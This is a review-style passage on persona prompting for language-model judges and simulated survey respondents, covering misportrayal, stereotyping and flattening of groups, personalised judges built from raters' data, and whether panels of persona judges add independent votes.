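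Online text rarely states who wrote it. When the words "a blind person" appear, the author may well be sighted. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, argue that a model told to speak as a member of a group may therefore reproduce what outsiders think of that group, which they call misportrayal.

They tested it with 3,200 people and 16 identities. Some people answered questions as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023 answered the same questions 100 times under each persona. The researchers then checked which set of human answers the models' answers resembled more, using six measures of similarity in wording, meaning or overall position.

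When models were asked what it is like to belong to a persona's group, their answers were often significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers. Across four models and six measures, this was true in 23 of the 24 comparisons for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

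However, neither the personas nor the human participants' own identities made much difference on the two tasks closest to judging. In one, people and models explained whether three messages were toxic, with personas that named a race. In the other, they rewrote text more positively, with personas that named a gender. The toxicity task is the most direct test of misportrayal in judging, and its result was negative, but three messages are too few to rule out an effect on ratings.

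Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect support for the idea in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*. They compared persona prompting with OpinionGPT, a set of models fine-tuned on Reddit answers by members of particular groups, such as Germans or women. Both approaches used Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, to answer 193 questions from the World Values Survey for ten groups. Both usually brought the model's answers closer to the group's real ones, and fine-tuning brought them closer than the persona did for eight of the ten groups. This would be expected if a model learns more from text by a group's members than from text about them. But fine-tuning changes a model in many ways, so who wrote the text may not explain the difference.

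### Measuring caricature

Stereotyped writing can also arise when a model makes the persona's identity the subject of whatever it writes. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, developed a measure of this. GPT-4 wrote 100 texts in each of these conditions:

- a persona writing about a topic, such as a non-binary person posting about computers;
- an unspecified "person" writing about the same topic;
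- the persona writing with no topic given.

A classifier first tried to tell the persona's texts on the topic from the unspecified person's. If it could not, the texts were not caricatures. If it could, the researchers measured how far the persona had displaced the topic. They used the words typical of each to define a line through a space of numerical text representations, running from the topic to the persona, and calculated how well each set of texts aligned with it. With $a_{p,t}$ for the persona on the topic, $a_t$ for the unspecified person on the topic and $a_p$ for the persona with no topic, the exaggeration score is

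$$E = \frac{a_{p,t} - a_t}{a_p - a_t}$$

A score of 0 means the persona's texts focus on the topic as much as anyone else's, and a score of 1 means they focus on identity as much as texts with no topic.

In simulated forum posts, exaggeration was highest for the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and lower for the woman, man and Asian personas. Broad topics such as "health" produced more caricature than specific ones such as overcoming a fear of driving.

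Both patterns fit poorly with how personas affect judges. A judge responds to one particular text, which is about as specific as a topic can be, so its ratings should show little caricature. Yet the woman persona, one of the least exaggerated in the forum posts, substantially distorted offensiveness ratings. A low caricature score also doesn't mean that a persona is free of stereotypes. When given no topic, GPT-4 as a woman praised a new vacuum cleaner. Cheng and colleagues showed that GPT-4 caricatured some groups in open-ended writing, but their measure doesn't predict which personas will distort a numerical judgment.

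### Too little variety within groups

All four models tested by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also flattened groups, giving less varied answers than the groups' real members on nearly every measure. Across 100 responses to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. The researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, to get more varied answers, but GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers varied in meaning as much as people's did.

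One explanation for why personas flatten the variety within a demographic group is that training a model to predict text rewards the most likely output. This is doubtful because the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the data. A perfectly trained model would therefore preserve the data's variety.

Later training is a more likely cause. Occhipinti and colleagues measured how widely models spread their probability across the five ratings, from 0 for a single answer to 1 for an even spread. Base models averaged 0.92 and instruction-tuned models 0.27. One of the four flattened models in the earlier study, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, was trained on conversations with the moralising replies removed. This suggests that flattening can occur without training in caution, though other parts of fine-tuning may still cause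 it.

Flattening could turn a small group difference into a stereotype. Suppose 45% of all raters find a comment offensive, but 55% of one group do. A judge that always gives the majority's answer would call the comment inoffensive without a persona and offensive with that group's persona, turning a difference of 10 percentage points into one of 100. If the shares were 20% and 30%, the same judge would show no difference. This mechanism could explain exaggeration on individual texts, but it can raise a judge's average rating only if there is already a lean in one direction. No study covered here has tested it on ratings.

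Williams and colleagues found flattening in survey answers too. Their personas reduced the variety of answers below that of the same model without a persona, often collapsing them into a single response. They also tested whether the answers fitted together. In real populations, groups that value authority more may also value religion more, so answers to the two questions rise and fall together. The researchers calculated such correlations for every pair of suitable questions, using each group's average answers, and compared the pattern with the one in the human survey:

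| Source of answers | Match with human pattern, individual questions | Match with human pattern, 12 broad topics |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Fine-tuning on the group's own text | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Human answers shuffled to remove the pattern | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| Two random halves of the human survey | 0.999 | 0.997 |

A persona can therefore bring a model's individual answers closer to a group's without reproducing how the group's views relate to each other. Fine-tuning gave better individual answers but reproduced those relationships even less well. The comparison covers only averages for ten overlapping groups and one small model, so it is weak evidence about whether a persona resembles an individual person. But it provides no evidence that naming a group makes a model adopt that group's whole outlook.

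### Do some attributes send conflicting signals?

Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that agreement usually peaked with one to three persona attributes. In 12 of their 25 model-task pairs, using no persona worked best. They looked for an explanation in the structure of the human ratings.

Supplying every attribute significantly lowered agreement in 12 of 20 cases on the four tasks scored with weighted kappa, and raised it in two. Toxicity was the exception. The paper describes significant losses on that task for most models, but its detailed results show a significant loss relative to no profile only for DeepSeek, and Qwen's kappa rose from 0.157 to 0.240.

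To explain why some attributes help and others hurt, the researchers measured three properties of each:

- **Magnitude** is how much an attribute contributes to predicting people's labels from their demographics alone.
- **Learnability** is how well a simple classifier predicts the labels when it can weight each word differently for each group. For example, the word "threat" might count for more with women than with men.
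- **Directional coherence** is whether the groups within an attribute weight words in similar ways. The researchers took the 200 most influential words, correlated the weights for each pair of groups and averaged the results. A positive value means that the groups respond to the same words, and a negative one that words pushing one group's ratings up tend to push the other's down.

Magnitude did not predict which attributes would help, as none of its 25 correlations with the models' agreement was significant. Learnability did somewhat better on toxicity, where it correlated significantly with Qwen's results (0.71). On offensiveness, though, more learnable attributes tended to give worse agreement, with correlations of −0.7 or −0.8 in four of the five models. Those correlations are based on only five attributes, so a few changes in rank could alter them greatly.

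Kamruzzaman and colleagues propose that the contradiction can be explained by how coherent each demographic signal is. For toxicity, race and LGBTQ status had fairly coherent signals (+0.25 and +0.21) and appeared in many of the best profiles. For sentiment, men and women weighted words in strongly opposed ways (−0.63), and naming the rater's gender helped little.

But other results in the same paper don't fit this explanation. On offensiveness, age was more coherent than race (+0.14 against +0.06), yet naming age significantly lowered agreement in four models. Race was the only attribute that significantly raised agreement in any model. On toxicity, the importance of religion had a coherence of almost zero but was Gemma's best attribute.

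The reasoning behind the proposal is also incomplete. A judge prompted to respond as "a woman" has to match only women's responses, so disagreement between women and men need not make the judge less accurate. If anything, gender should be most informative when women and men respond to words in opposite ways. Coherence may still matter if models cannot separate the two groups' responses, but this is conjecture.

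### What changes inside the model

The same researchers checked whether a persona that changed more of a model's internal activity also improved its ratings. For each text, they recorded the ten most active neurons in every layer, with and without a persona, and calculated the share that appeared only with the persona. They reasoned that a larger share might mean the model was using more knowledge about the group.

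On toxicity, attributes that activated more new neurons tended to give better agreement in four of the five models, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.77. But on the emotion task, the correlation was −0.98 for Gemma and −0.77 for Llama. Personas activated more new neurons in DeepSeek than in any other model, yet DeepSeek did best without a persona on four of the five tasks.

New activity therefore shows only that the persona changed the model's processing, and that change may make its ratings better or worse. The researchers did not switch any of these neurons on or off, so they could not tell whether the neurons caused the changes in agreement.

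### Does it matter how the prompt introduces the identity?

Explicit labels might trigger stereotypes that a less direct cue would avoid. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, using nine kinds of prompt, five models and 15 combinations of race and gender. The prompt told the model "You are a Hispanic woman", asked it to think of a Hispanic woman, or presented an interview in which the persona had already stated its identity. It gave the identity as an ordinary label, a form-like phrase such as "a person of gender female", or a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia".

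The models wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles, and the researchers counted the words that appeared significantly more often for one group than for White or male personas. Using names and interviews reduced this count in all five models. It also reduced the share of Black personas described with words such as "resilience" and "strength". When one model was asked to think of a person explicitly labeled Hispanic, it wrote the self-description in a language other than English 98.8% of the time. With the interview format, it always wrote in English.

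Wording had much less effect on the accuracy of survey answers. The best model's answers were an average distance of 0.14 from the real group's answers with a direct label and 0.12 with an interview, compared with 0.25 for random answers. Using a name instead of a label did not improve accuracy. Two of the larger models did worse than random, partly because they were badly overconfident. Llama-3.3-70B put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single answer in 88% of cases, though it often identified the group's majority view.

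In these surveys, the best model's answers were closest to the real ones for Black personas and furthest for White ones. This is the reverse of the pattern in offensiveness ratings, and it suggests that personas don't always represent minorities worst.

How a prompt introduces an identity clearly affects how stereotyped a model's writing is, but there is no good evidence that any particular format makes its ratings more faithful. Lutz and colleagues tested self-descriptions and survey answers, so their results don't show whether an interview format would improve a judge's ratings. Hu and Collier found that reordering or paraphrasing the rater's attributes made little difference.

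### What instruction tuning might add

None of these explanations accounts for why only the instruction-tuned judges became less faithful to some groups while improving for others. Base judges also learn from text about groups and receive the same weak labels. Because the comparison used matched versions of the same models, it is the strongest evidence that later training contributes to the problem, though it doesn't identify which part of that training is responsible.

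Safety training may be one cause. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* found that different personas gave very similar answers, and that the persona that best matched a group was often not the group's own. The paper suggests that safety training gives models a rigid way of reasoning about sensitive topics, which a persona cannot override. That would explain why some personas change ratings too little, but not why the woman persona raised offensiveness ratings too much. A speculative explanation is that a model trained to be especially careful about offending women or minorities might rate everything as more offensive when such a group is mentioned.

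The woman persona also changed base models' offensiveness ratings, but it lowered them instead of raising them. To find which stage of training reverses the effect, researchers could repeat the test on copies of a model saved after each stage.

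## Does describing a particular person work better than naming a group?

Demographic labels reveal little about individual ratings, so researchers can instead describe one real person and have the judge predict that person's ratings. A person usually gives each text a single rating, rather than a spread of ratings like a group's, so researchers can count how often the judge is correct. They can also estimate a group's distribution by having the judge predict each member's ratings.

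People don't always answer the same question the same way, though. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, asked 1,052 Americans the same survey questions twice, two weeks apart, and only 79.5% of the answers matched. A judge that predicts 75% of someone's answers may therefore be doing very well.

Researchers have tried several kinds of information about the person:

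- demographics, sometimes with personality traits;
- a description of the person's values, which the person writes or a model infers;
- the person's past ratings;
- the person's reasons for those ratings;
- a long interview or a set of survey answers.

### Thin profiles and stated certainty

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, an early direct test, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) showed four models a real person's profile and two responses, and asked which response fitted that person. The profiles were mostly demographic, but some included personality traits or a self-description. GPT-4 did best, averaging 72.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

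That average includes Personal Reddit, a dataset in which one of the two responses openly reflects the profile, so the task is closer to reading comprehension. GPT-4 averaged 65% on the other three datasets, which are PRISM (which chatbot replies people preferred), OpinionQA (answers to American opinion surveys) and Empathetic Conversations (reactions to upsetting news articles).

The researchers blame what they call persona sparsity, meaning that a profile often lacks the facts that matter for the question. Knowing that someone is a doctor doesn't reveal what they like to drink. They therefore asked each model to state its certainty from 1 to 100 and used 80 as the cutoff for a high-certainty answer. GPT-4's results were:

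| Dataset | Accuracy, all cases | High-certainty cases | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | 95% | 243 of 523 (46%) | 94% | 95% |
| PRISM | 73% | 120 of 991 (12%) | 90% | 70% |
| OpinionQA | 63% | 480 of 3,015 (16%) | 80% | 60% |
| Empathetic Conversations | 59% | 4 of 506 (1%) | 100% | 59% |

On PRISM and OpinionQA, GPT-4's certainty indicated to some extent whether it had enough information about the person. It was also less often highly certain when the profile contained less. When the profile gave only location, education and ethnicity, the number of high-certainty OpinionQA cases halved to 239, and with just one of these attributes, such cases made up less than 1% of the total.

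Other models used the scale differently. GPT-3.5 put 97% of its OpinionQA answers above the cutoff and was no more accurate on them than on the rest, while Cohere's Command R+ put only two answers above it. A certainty of 80 therefore means different things for different models, and anyone using a cutoff has to check it against real answers for each one.

Abstaining below the cutoff also leaves most questions unanswered. If a researcher accepted GPT-4's high-certainty answers on OpinionQA and asked the people themselves about everything else, the researcher would ask 16% fewer questions but accept about 95 wrong answers. If the researcher can't ask the people, the evaluation covers only that 16%, which is unlikely to be a fair sample. These are probably the cases where a person's profile strongly suggests an answer, so a system that handles unusual people badly could still score well.

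Dong, Hu and Collier also had crowd workers make the same predictions for 300 OpinionQA cases, with three workers voting on each. The workers were right 63.3% of the time and GPT-4 62.3%. This similar accuracy supports the idea that the profiles, rather than the model, were the main limitation. It also means that asking outside raters is a poor substitute for asking the person concerned.

The paper also reports that GPT-4 was more accurate than the human workers on high-certainty cases, at 79.2% (38 of 48) compared with 71.4% (30 of 42). But GPT-4 and the workers each chose their own high-certainty cases, and with so few cases, a gap of this size could easily be chance.

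### What a model learns from a rater's identity

Prompted models may do badly with demographics because they have never learned how background relates to ratings. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tried to teach them. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of conversations with chatbots. For each rating, the model saw the text and one of the following:

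- nothing about the rater;
- the rater's age, gender, race and education;
- an arbitrary ID number for the rater;
- both the attributes and the ID.

When the model predicted how known raters would label new texts, the attributes improved its predictions on all five tasks. The ID improved them much more, and adding the attributes to the ID made almost no difference. When the raters were new, the attributes and the ID each gave at most a negligible gain over the text alone.

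An ID can't help with a new rater, because a number such as 72 is informative only if the model has seen how rater 72 labelled other texts. Attributes didn't help with new raters either, though they should have if the model had learned anything general about, say, older women with a college degree. To find out why, the researchers compared known raters who had a unique combination of attributes with those who had a common one. Attributes helped mainly with the first group and gave no consistent gain for the second.

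The attributes had been effectively identifying individual raters. Suppose the training data contain only one Asian woman aged 60 to 64 with a graduate degree, and she rarely finds anything offensive. The model can learn to predict low ratings for that profile, which works for her other ratings but may fail for another woman who fits it. Researchers who train and test a model on the same raters could easily mistake its accuracy for knowledge about the group.

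The gain from IDs shows that people rate in consistent ways that a model can learn. Models with IDs also better predicted the spread of ratings on texts that raters disagreed on. Adding the attributes to the ID helped very little, so they seem to contain little about these raters beyond what their past ratings show.

The evidence comes mostly from one small model and from raters in the United States. The offensiveness and politeness ratings are again from POPQUORN. Orlikowski and colleagues point out that Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) found the opposite, that demographics improved predictions and IDs made them worse. The result may therefore depend on the dataset or on how the model uses the information.

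### Inferring values from past ratings

One way to give a judge information about a new rater is to include some of that rater's past ratings in the prompt. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared this with a more readable alternative, the value profile. This is a short description of the values that might explain a person's ratings, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote each profile from a person's past ratings, and Gemma 2 9B then predicted that person's other ratings. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma separately for each kind of information and tested it on people who were not in its training data.

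They measured how much each kind of information $R$ about the rater improved the predictions:

$$I(R) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln p(y \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln p(y \mid x, R)\right]$$

Here $y$ is the rating, $x$ is the text, and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the rating the person chose. If the information raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.6, the gain on that item is ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18.

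In all four of the large datasets the researchers focused on, past ratings were the most informative, and value profiles kept over 70% of the information in those ratings. Three of the datasets also recorded demographics. These improved predictions substantially only on OpinionQA, where political affiliation is a good guide to political opinions. For hate speech and chatbot safety, the improvement was small and not statistically significant. The fourth dataset attaches moral judgments to thousands of named values rather than to real people, so it is weaker evidence about individuals.

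Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into clusters that shared a value profile. The clusters predicted ratings better than the most useful single demographic attribute when there were no more clusters than demographic groups. They largely matched the split between liberals and conservatives on OpinionQA, but cut across all the demographic groups on DICES, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations.

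Just two clusters captured 60% of the usable information about raters on DICES. One cluster's profile describes a high tolerance for offensive language and a narrow definition of toxicity, and the other's describes sensitivity to potential harm. Much of the difference between these raters is therefore their threshold for calling something unsafe, which a few past ratings can reveal but age or race mostly can't.

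Personality may also be more informative than demographics. In *Persona-E²* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with measured personality traits reported their emotional reactions to 3,111 short texts. People with similar traits agreed more with each other than with the other participants, and giving models the traits improved their predictions. But the biggest difference in agreement, 26 percentage points, was in a cluster of three people. In the largest cluster, which had 11 people, the difference was 8 points.

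### Do a rater's reasons help?

*PersonaJudge* (He, Qi et al., 2026) collected raters' reasons as well as their ratings, because two people can give the same rating for different reasons, and only one of those reasons may apply to the next text. Thirty-two trained raters compared pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and could choose either reply or "neutral". Afterwards, they watched a replay of their session and explained their decisions aloud. The researchers also logged behaviour such as clicks and time spent on each part of the page.

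Each rater judged 100 pairs per task. The researchers set aside 60 of these for testing and drew between one and eight examples from the other 40 to put in the prompt. The judge first predicted whether the rater would have a preference at all, and then which reply the rater would choose. Averaged over four models and all numbers of examples, accuracy was:

| Information about the rater | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
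|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past judgments and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Past judgments and behaviour | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past judgments, reasons and behaviour | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Reasons helped on both tasks, and behavioural signals made the judge worse. In the best setup, with eight examples and reasons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 9.9 points more accurate than the non-personalised judge on harmlessness and 5.8 points more accurate on helpfulness. Examples from a different rater helped much less, so the gain did not come only from showing the model how the task works.

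Yet the personalised judge did not beat a rule that always predicts the label a rater uses most often. On harmlessness, the most common label overall was "neutral", at 43.9%. The rule uses the same past labels as the judge but no language model, so it is a harder baseline to beat than a judge given no information about the rater.

The case for personalisation is strongest when a rater disagrees with the majority. He and colleagues emphasise that their judge found the rater's exact label in about 36% of such cases, while a judge that predicts the majority view would never be right. But choosing at random among three labels would be right about 33% of the time. The judge was also less accurate for raters who often disagreed with the group, whom a consensus judge already represents badly (the correlation was −0.68 on helpfulness).

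Examples of a person's own past scores may be more useful when experts apply very different standards. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, collected 3,109 expert scores for 307 product ideas on qualities such as technical validity and market size. On several qualities, the experts' agreement was close to zero or negative. Language model judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 family predicted an expert's scores from the scoring instructions alone, from other experts' past scores, or from that expert's own past scores.

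Using the expert's own scores as examples worked best for most qualities and model sizes, and the advantage was larger in bigger models. Since both sets of examples showed how to use the scale, the difference must come from information about the expert. Some of that information is probably how strictly the expert scores, because the experts' average scores varied widely. Hirota and colleagues discarded predictions with a stated certainty below 80, so their results exclude the judge's least certain predictions.

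### What a two-hour interview adds

Interviews provide the most detailed descriptions. In the study by Park and colleagues, an AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours about their life story and views on society. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. Models answered the same questions in the role of each participant, using different amounts of information about that person.

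*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) repeats the study's best-known result, that the interview-based simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants' own answers two weeks later. The researchers have since repeated the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added more comparisons:

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Relative to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
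| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 75% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A score of 85% is less impressive when always guessing the most common answer scores 75%. The gains over demographics are still large, at 9 points for the interview and 12 for both sources together. Using demographics scored only about one point higher than guessing the most common answer, even with a far stronger model than most of those in the rating studies. The short self-description, a paragraph people wrote about their background and personality, added almost nothing.

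Detailed descriptions also reduced stereotyping. With demographics alone, the model's answers matched those it gave when no person was specified 75% of the time, but matched the real person's only 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, they matched the answers for no specified person 64% of the time and the real person's 73% of the time.

Removing a random 80% of the interview transcript lowered the model's accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A bullet-point summary reached 68.7%, so what people said mattered more than how they said it. But in economic games with real money, none of the extra information made predictions more accurate, perhaps because what people say about themselves doesn't reliably predict what they do when money is at stake.

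No participant in this study rated a text, so its results apply to judging only by analogy. The survey answers may be the closest parallel to past ratings, since both show how a person responded to similar questions. Five of the researchers have stakes in companies that build simulations of people, although they designed the study and collected the data before those companies existed.

### Data from real people

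A personalised judge needs data from each person, so it can predict further ratings by people who have already taken part, but not the views of a group missing from the pool of raters.

Some kinds of data about a person take more time or money to collect than others. In the study by He and colleagues, the gains levelled off after four examples, so a judge may need only a few past ratings. Collecting reasons took about five times as long as collecting behavioural signals, but the behavioural signals were harmful. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 in total. That is worthwhile only if researchers use the simulations many times, on questions related to what the interview covered. For a single set of ratings, asking the people directly would be cheaper and more accurate.

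The information that helps a judge most can also reveal a lot about the person. A record of what someone finds offensive may expose their politics or religion, and a value profile states guesses about such things in plain words. Those guesses may be wrong, since different values can lead to the same ratings. Even basic demographics can identify someone in a small pool, as the hidden IDs in the fine-tuning experiment show. Dong, Hu and Collier argue that personalisation should always be optional and require explicit consent.

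Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people write or correct their own value profiles, which would give them more control over how a judge represents them. Short self-descriptions worked poorly, which is a reason for caution, but they were general and did not focus on the questions the model had to answer. Another option is to give the judge only the profile shared by a rater's cluster. On DICES and OpinionQA, profiles for eight clusters predicted ratings about as well as individual profiles did, but assigning a new person to a cluster still requires some of that person's ratings.

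## Does a panel of personas judge better than one judge?

A panel of invented personas needs no data from real people, so it is much easier to set up than a personalised judge. Someone grading a chatbot's medical advice might use a doctor persona and a patient persona, hoping the doctor will notice factual errors and the patient will notice confusing language.

There are two main ways to run a panel of personas. In one, each persona judges separately, and the verdict is the majority vote or the average score. In the other, the personas read each other's opinions and discuss the text before they vote. Separate votes help only if the judges make different mistakes, because a vote can't correct an error that most of the panel shares. Discussion could correct some of these errors, since a persona that spots a fault can point it out to the rest, but it can also spread mistakes. Both designs prompt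 the model separately for each judge. Asking for several raters' scores in one reply takes fewer model calls, but it lowered agreement with human assessors in Microsoft's search experiment.

### Different roles or just more judges?

An early test of discussion seemed to show that a panel needs different roles to work. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ChatEval*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compare two chatbots' answers to 80 open-ended questions. Two copies of the model took turns to comment for two rounds, and their votes decided the verdict. The copies had either different roles, such as a member of the general public and a critic, or the same role of "Annotator". The researchers compared the verdicts with the majority view of three human raters:

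| Model | Panel | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | One judge | 53.8% | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 | Two judges, same role | 53.8% | 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5 | Two judges, different roles | 60.0% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 | One judge | 61.3% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | Two judges, different roles | 63.8% | 0.40 |

For GPT-3.5, a second judge with the same role did not raise accuracy, while judges with different roles raised it by 6.2 points. But on 80 questions, that is a difference of only five verdicts, and GPT-4 gained two. Even if the different roles corrected five verdicts and introduced no errors, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.06.

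FairEval, a method without roles, did almost as well as the panel with different roles. It has one model judge each pair of answers several times, in both orders, and averages the scores. Its accuracy was 58.7% with GPT-3.5 and 62.5% with GPT-4, in each case one fewer correct verdict than the panel.

In ChatEval, how the judges communicated mattered about as much as their roles. GPT-3.5's accuracy was 60% when the judges took turns but 55% when they all wrote at once. Accuracy peaked at 62.5% with three or four roles and fell with five, and longer discussions didn't help. ChatEval is therefore weak evidence that diverse roles improve judgment, and its comparison of same and different roles covers only a model from 2023.

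Chan and colleagues wrote their roles by hand. In *Multi-Agent-as-Judge*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) automated this step with a system called MAJ-Eval. According to *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey of such systems, MAJ-Eval extracts the qualities that matter in a field from documents such as research papers and builds personas around them. It then groups the personas by type of stakeholder. In medicine, for example, clinicians might form one group and patients another. Each group debates internally, and an aggregator combines the groups' feedback into final scores.

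In tests in education and medicine, MAJ-Eval's scores matched experts' ratings more closely than scores from existing LLM judges and conventional metrics did. The improvement may come from the criteria the personas include from the documents rather than from the personas themselves. Giving a single judge the same criteria would show how much the personas and the debate add.

### What discussion does to a verdict

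*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how debate affects known biases in LLM judges, using ChatEval's general public and critic roles. The general public judge scored two answers, the critic challenged the scores, and the judge kept or revised them. The debate ran for three rounds.

The researchers ran each debate with the normal prompt and again with a change meant to trigger a particular bias, and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. One change swapped the order of the answers. The others lengthened one answer, claimed that most people preferred one of them, or asked the judges to reason through the task first. When the order of the answers changed, the share of 480 verdicts that stayed the same was:

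| Judge | Critic | Before debate | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 79.3% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 81.4% | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | 77.2% | 59.4% | 61.7% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | 77.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |

Consistency fell after the first round in every pairing and for all four kinds of bias, and rarely recovered much. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. But some of the fall may be noise, because a debate whose outcome varies from run to run would also score as inconsistent. Running the same debate twice, with nothing changed, would show how much. The prompt also encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, and the experiment had no version without roles, so the critic's role may have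 caused some of the fall.

A panel was more stable when its judges did not argue. In a second arrangement, several models judged separately, and a final judge read their verdicts, then gave its own or chose one of theirs. On another dataset, GPT-4o-mini kept the same verdict after a change of order 79.3% of the time when judging alone, and 85.4% when it read the verdicts of four models, including its own, and then wrote a final one. But across all the biases and settings, this arrangement was slightly less consistent than a single judge.

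Personas also failed to improve a debate based on a real disagreement between experts. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, a study of tutoring by He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), two experts sorted tutors' remarks into about 30 categories, such as giving a hint or praising effort. They disagreed about 336 remarks and agreed on final labels after discussion. The researchers then gave each expert's original label to a copy of GPT-4o and had the two copies debate for up to ten rounds.

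The debates reached the experts' final label 52.1% of the time without personas and 47.6% of the time when each copy also had a persona based on its expert's PhD thesis. If the experts always settled on one of their two original labels, picking between those labels at random would be right half the time, so the debates seem to have reproduced little of the experts' reasoning, with or without personas.

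### How many independent votes does a panel contain?

Separate voting avoids the problems of debate, but its value depends on how often the judges are wrong about the same items. Suppose a panel has $k$ judges, and record 1 for each wrong verdict and 0 for each right one. If every judge's errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of judges has error correlation $\rho$, the variance of the panel's average error is

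$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)\rho\right]$$

With $n$ independent judges, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.4, this is 9/4.2, or about 2.1. Adding judges soon stops helping, because the number of effective votes can never exceed $1/\rho$:

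| Error correlation | 3 judges | 9 judges | 32 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 32 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven families, all given the same prompt and no personas. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes.

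The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% if they had voted independently. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent voting would produce fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time. On two related tasks, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

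Changing the prompt for the whole panel barely helped. Rewording it or reversing the order of the labels left the count at about 2.2, and asking for written reasoning lowered it to 1.9. With one exception, alternatives to a plain majority vote closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the estimate for independent judges. The exception was unstable, closing more of the gap on one dataset but doing worse than a plain majority vote on another.

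Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested a much larger panel of 32 models on the same three kinds of task and found a similar result of only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. All the models received the same instructions, with no personas.

They also asked how many randomly chosen people it would take to estimate the spread of human answers as accurately as the panel does. This measure matters more when there is no single right answer. The 32 models matched between 2.3 and 3.8 people on the language tasks, and a different panel of 32 matched only 1.5 people when judging whether online comments were toxic. If further models behaved like those already on the panels, adding them would never raise the figure above about four people on any of the language tasks.

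Varying the prompt from judge to judge may help more than changing it in the same way for the whole panel. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges by giving five small open-weight models two kinds of prompt each. One asked the model to choose between two answers, and the other asked it to rate both before choosing. The ten judges had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Judges built on the same model shared slightly fewer errors than judges built on different models on one dataset, but more on another. Changing the judging procedure can therefore sometimes make a model's errors less alike, but a persona usually leaves the procedure unchanged.

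| Panel | What differs between judges | Judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Model | 9 | 2.0–2.5 |
| Li and colleagues, language tasks | Model | 32 | 2.0–2.2 |
| Li and colleagues, toxicity | Model | 32 | 1.7 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small models | Model and prompt style | 10 | 2.9–3.5 |
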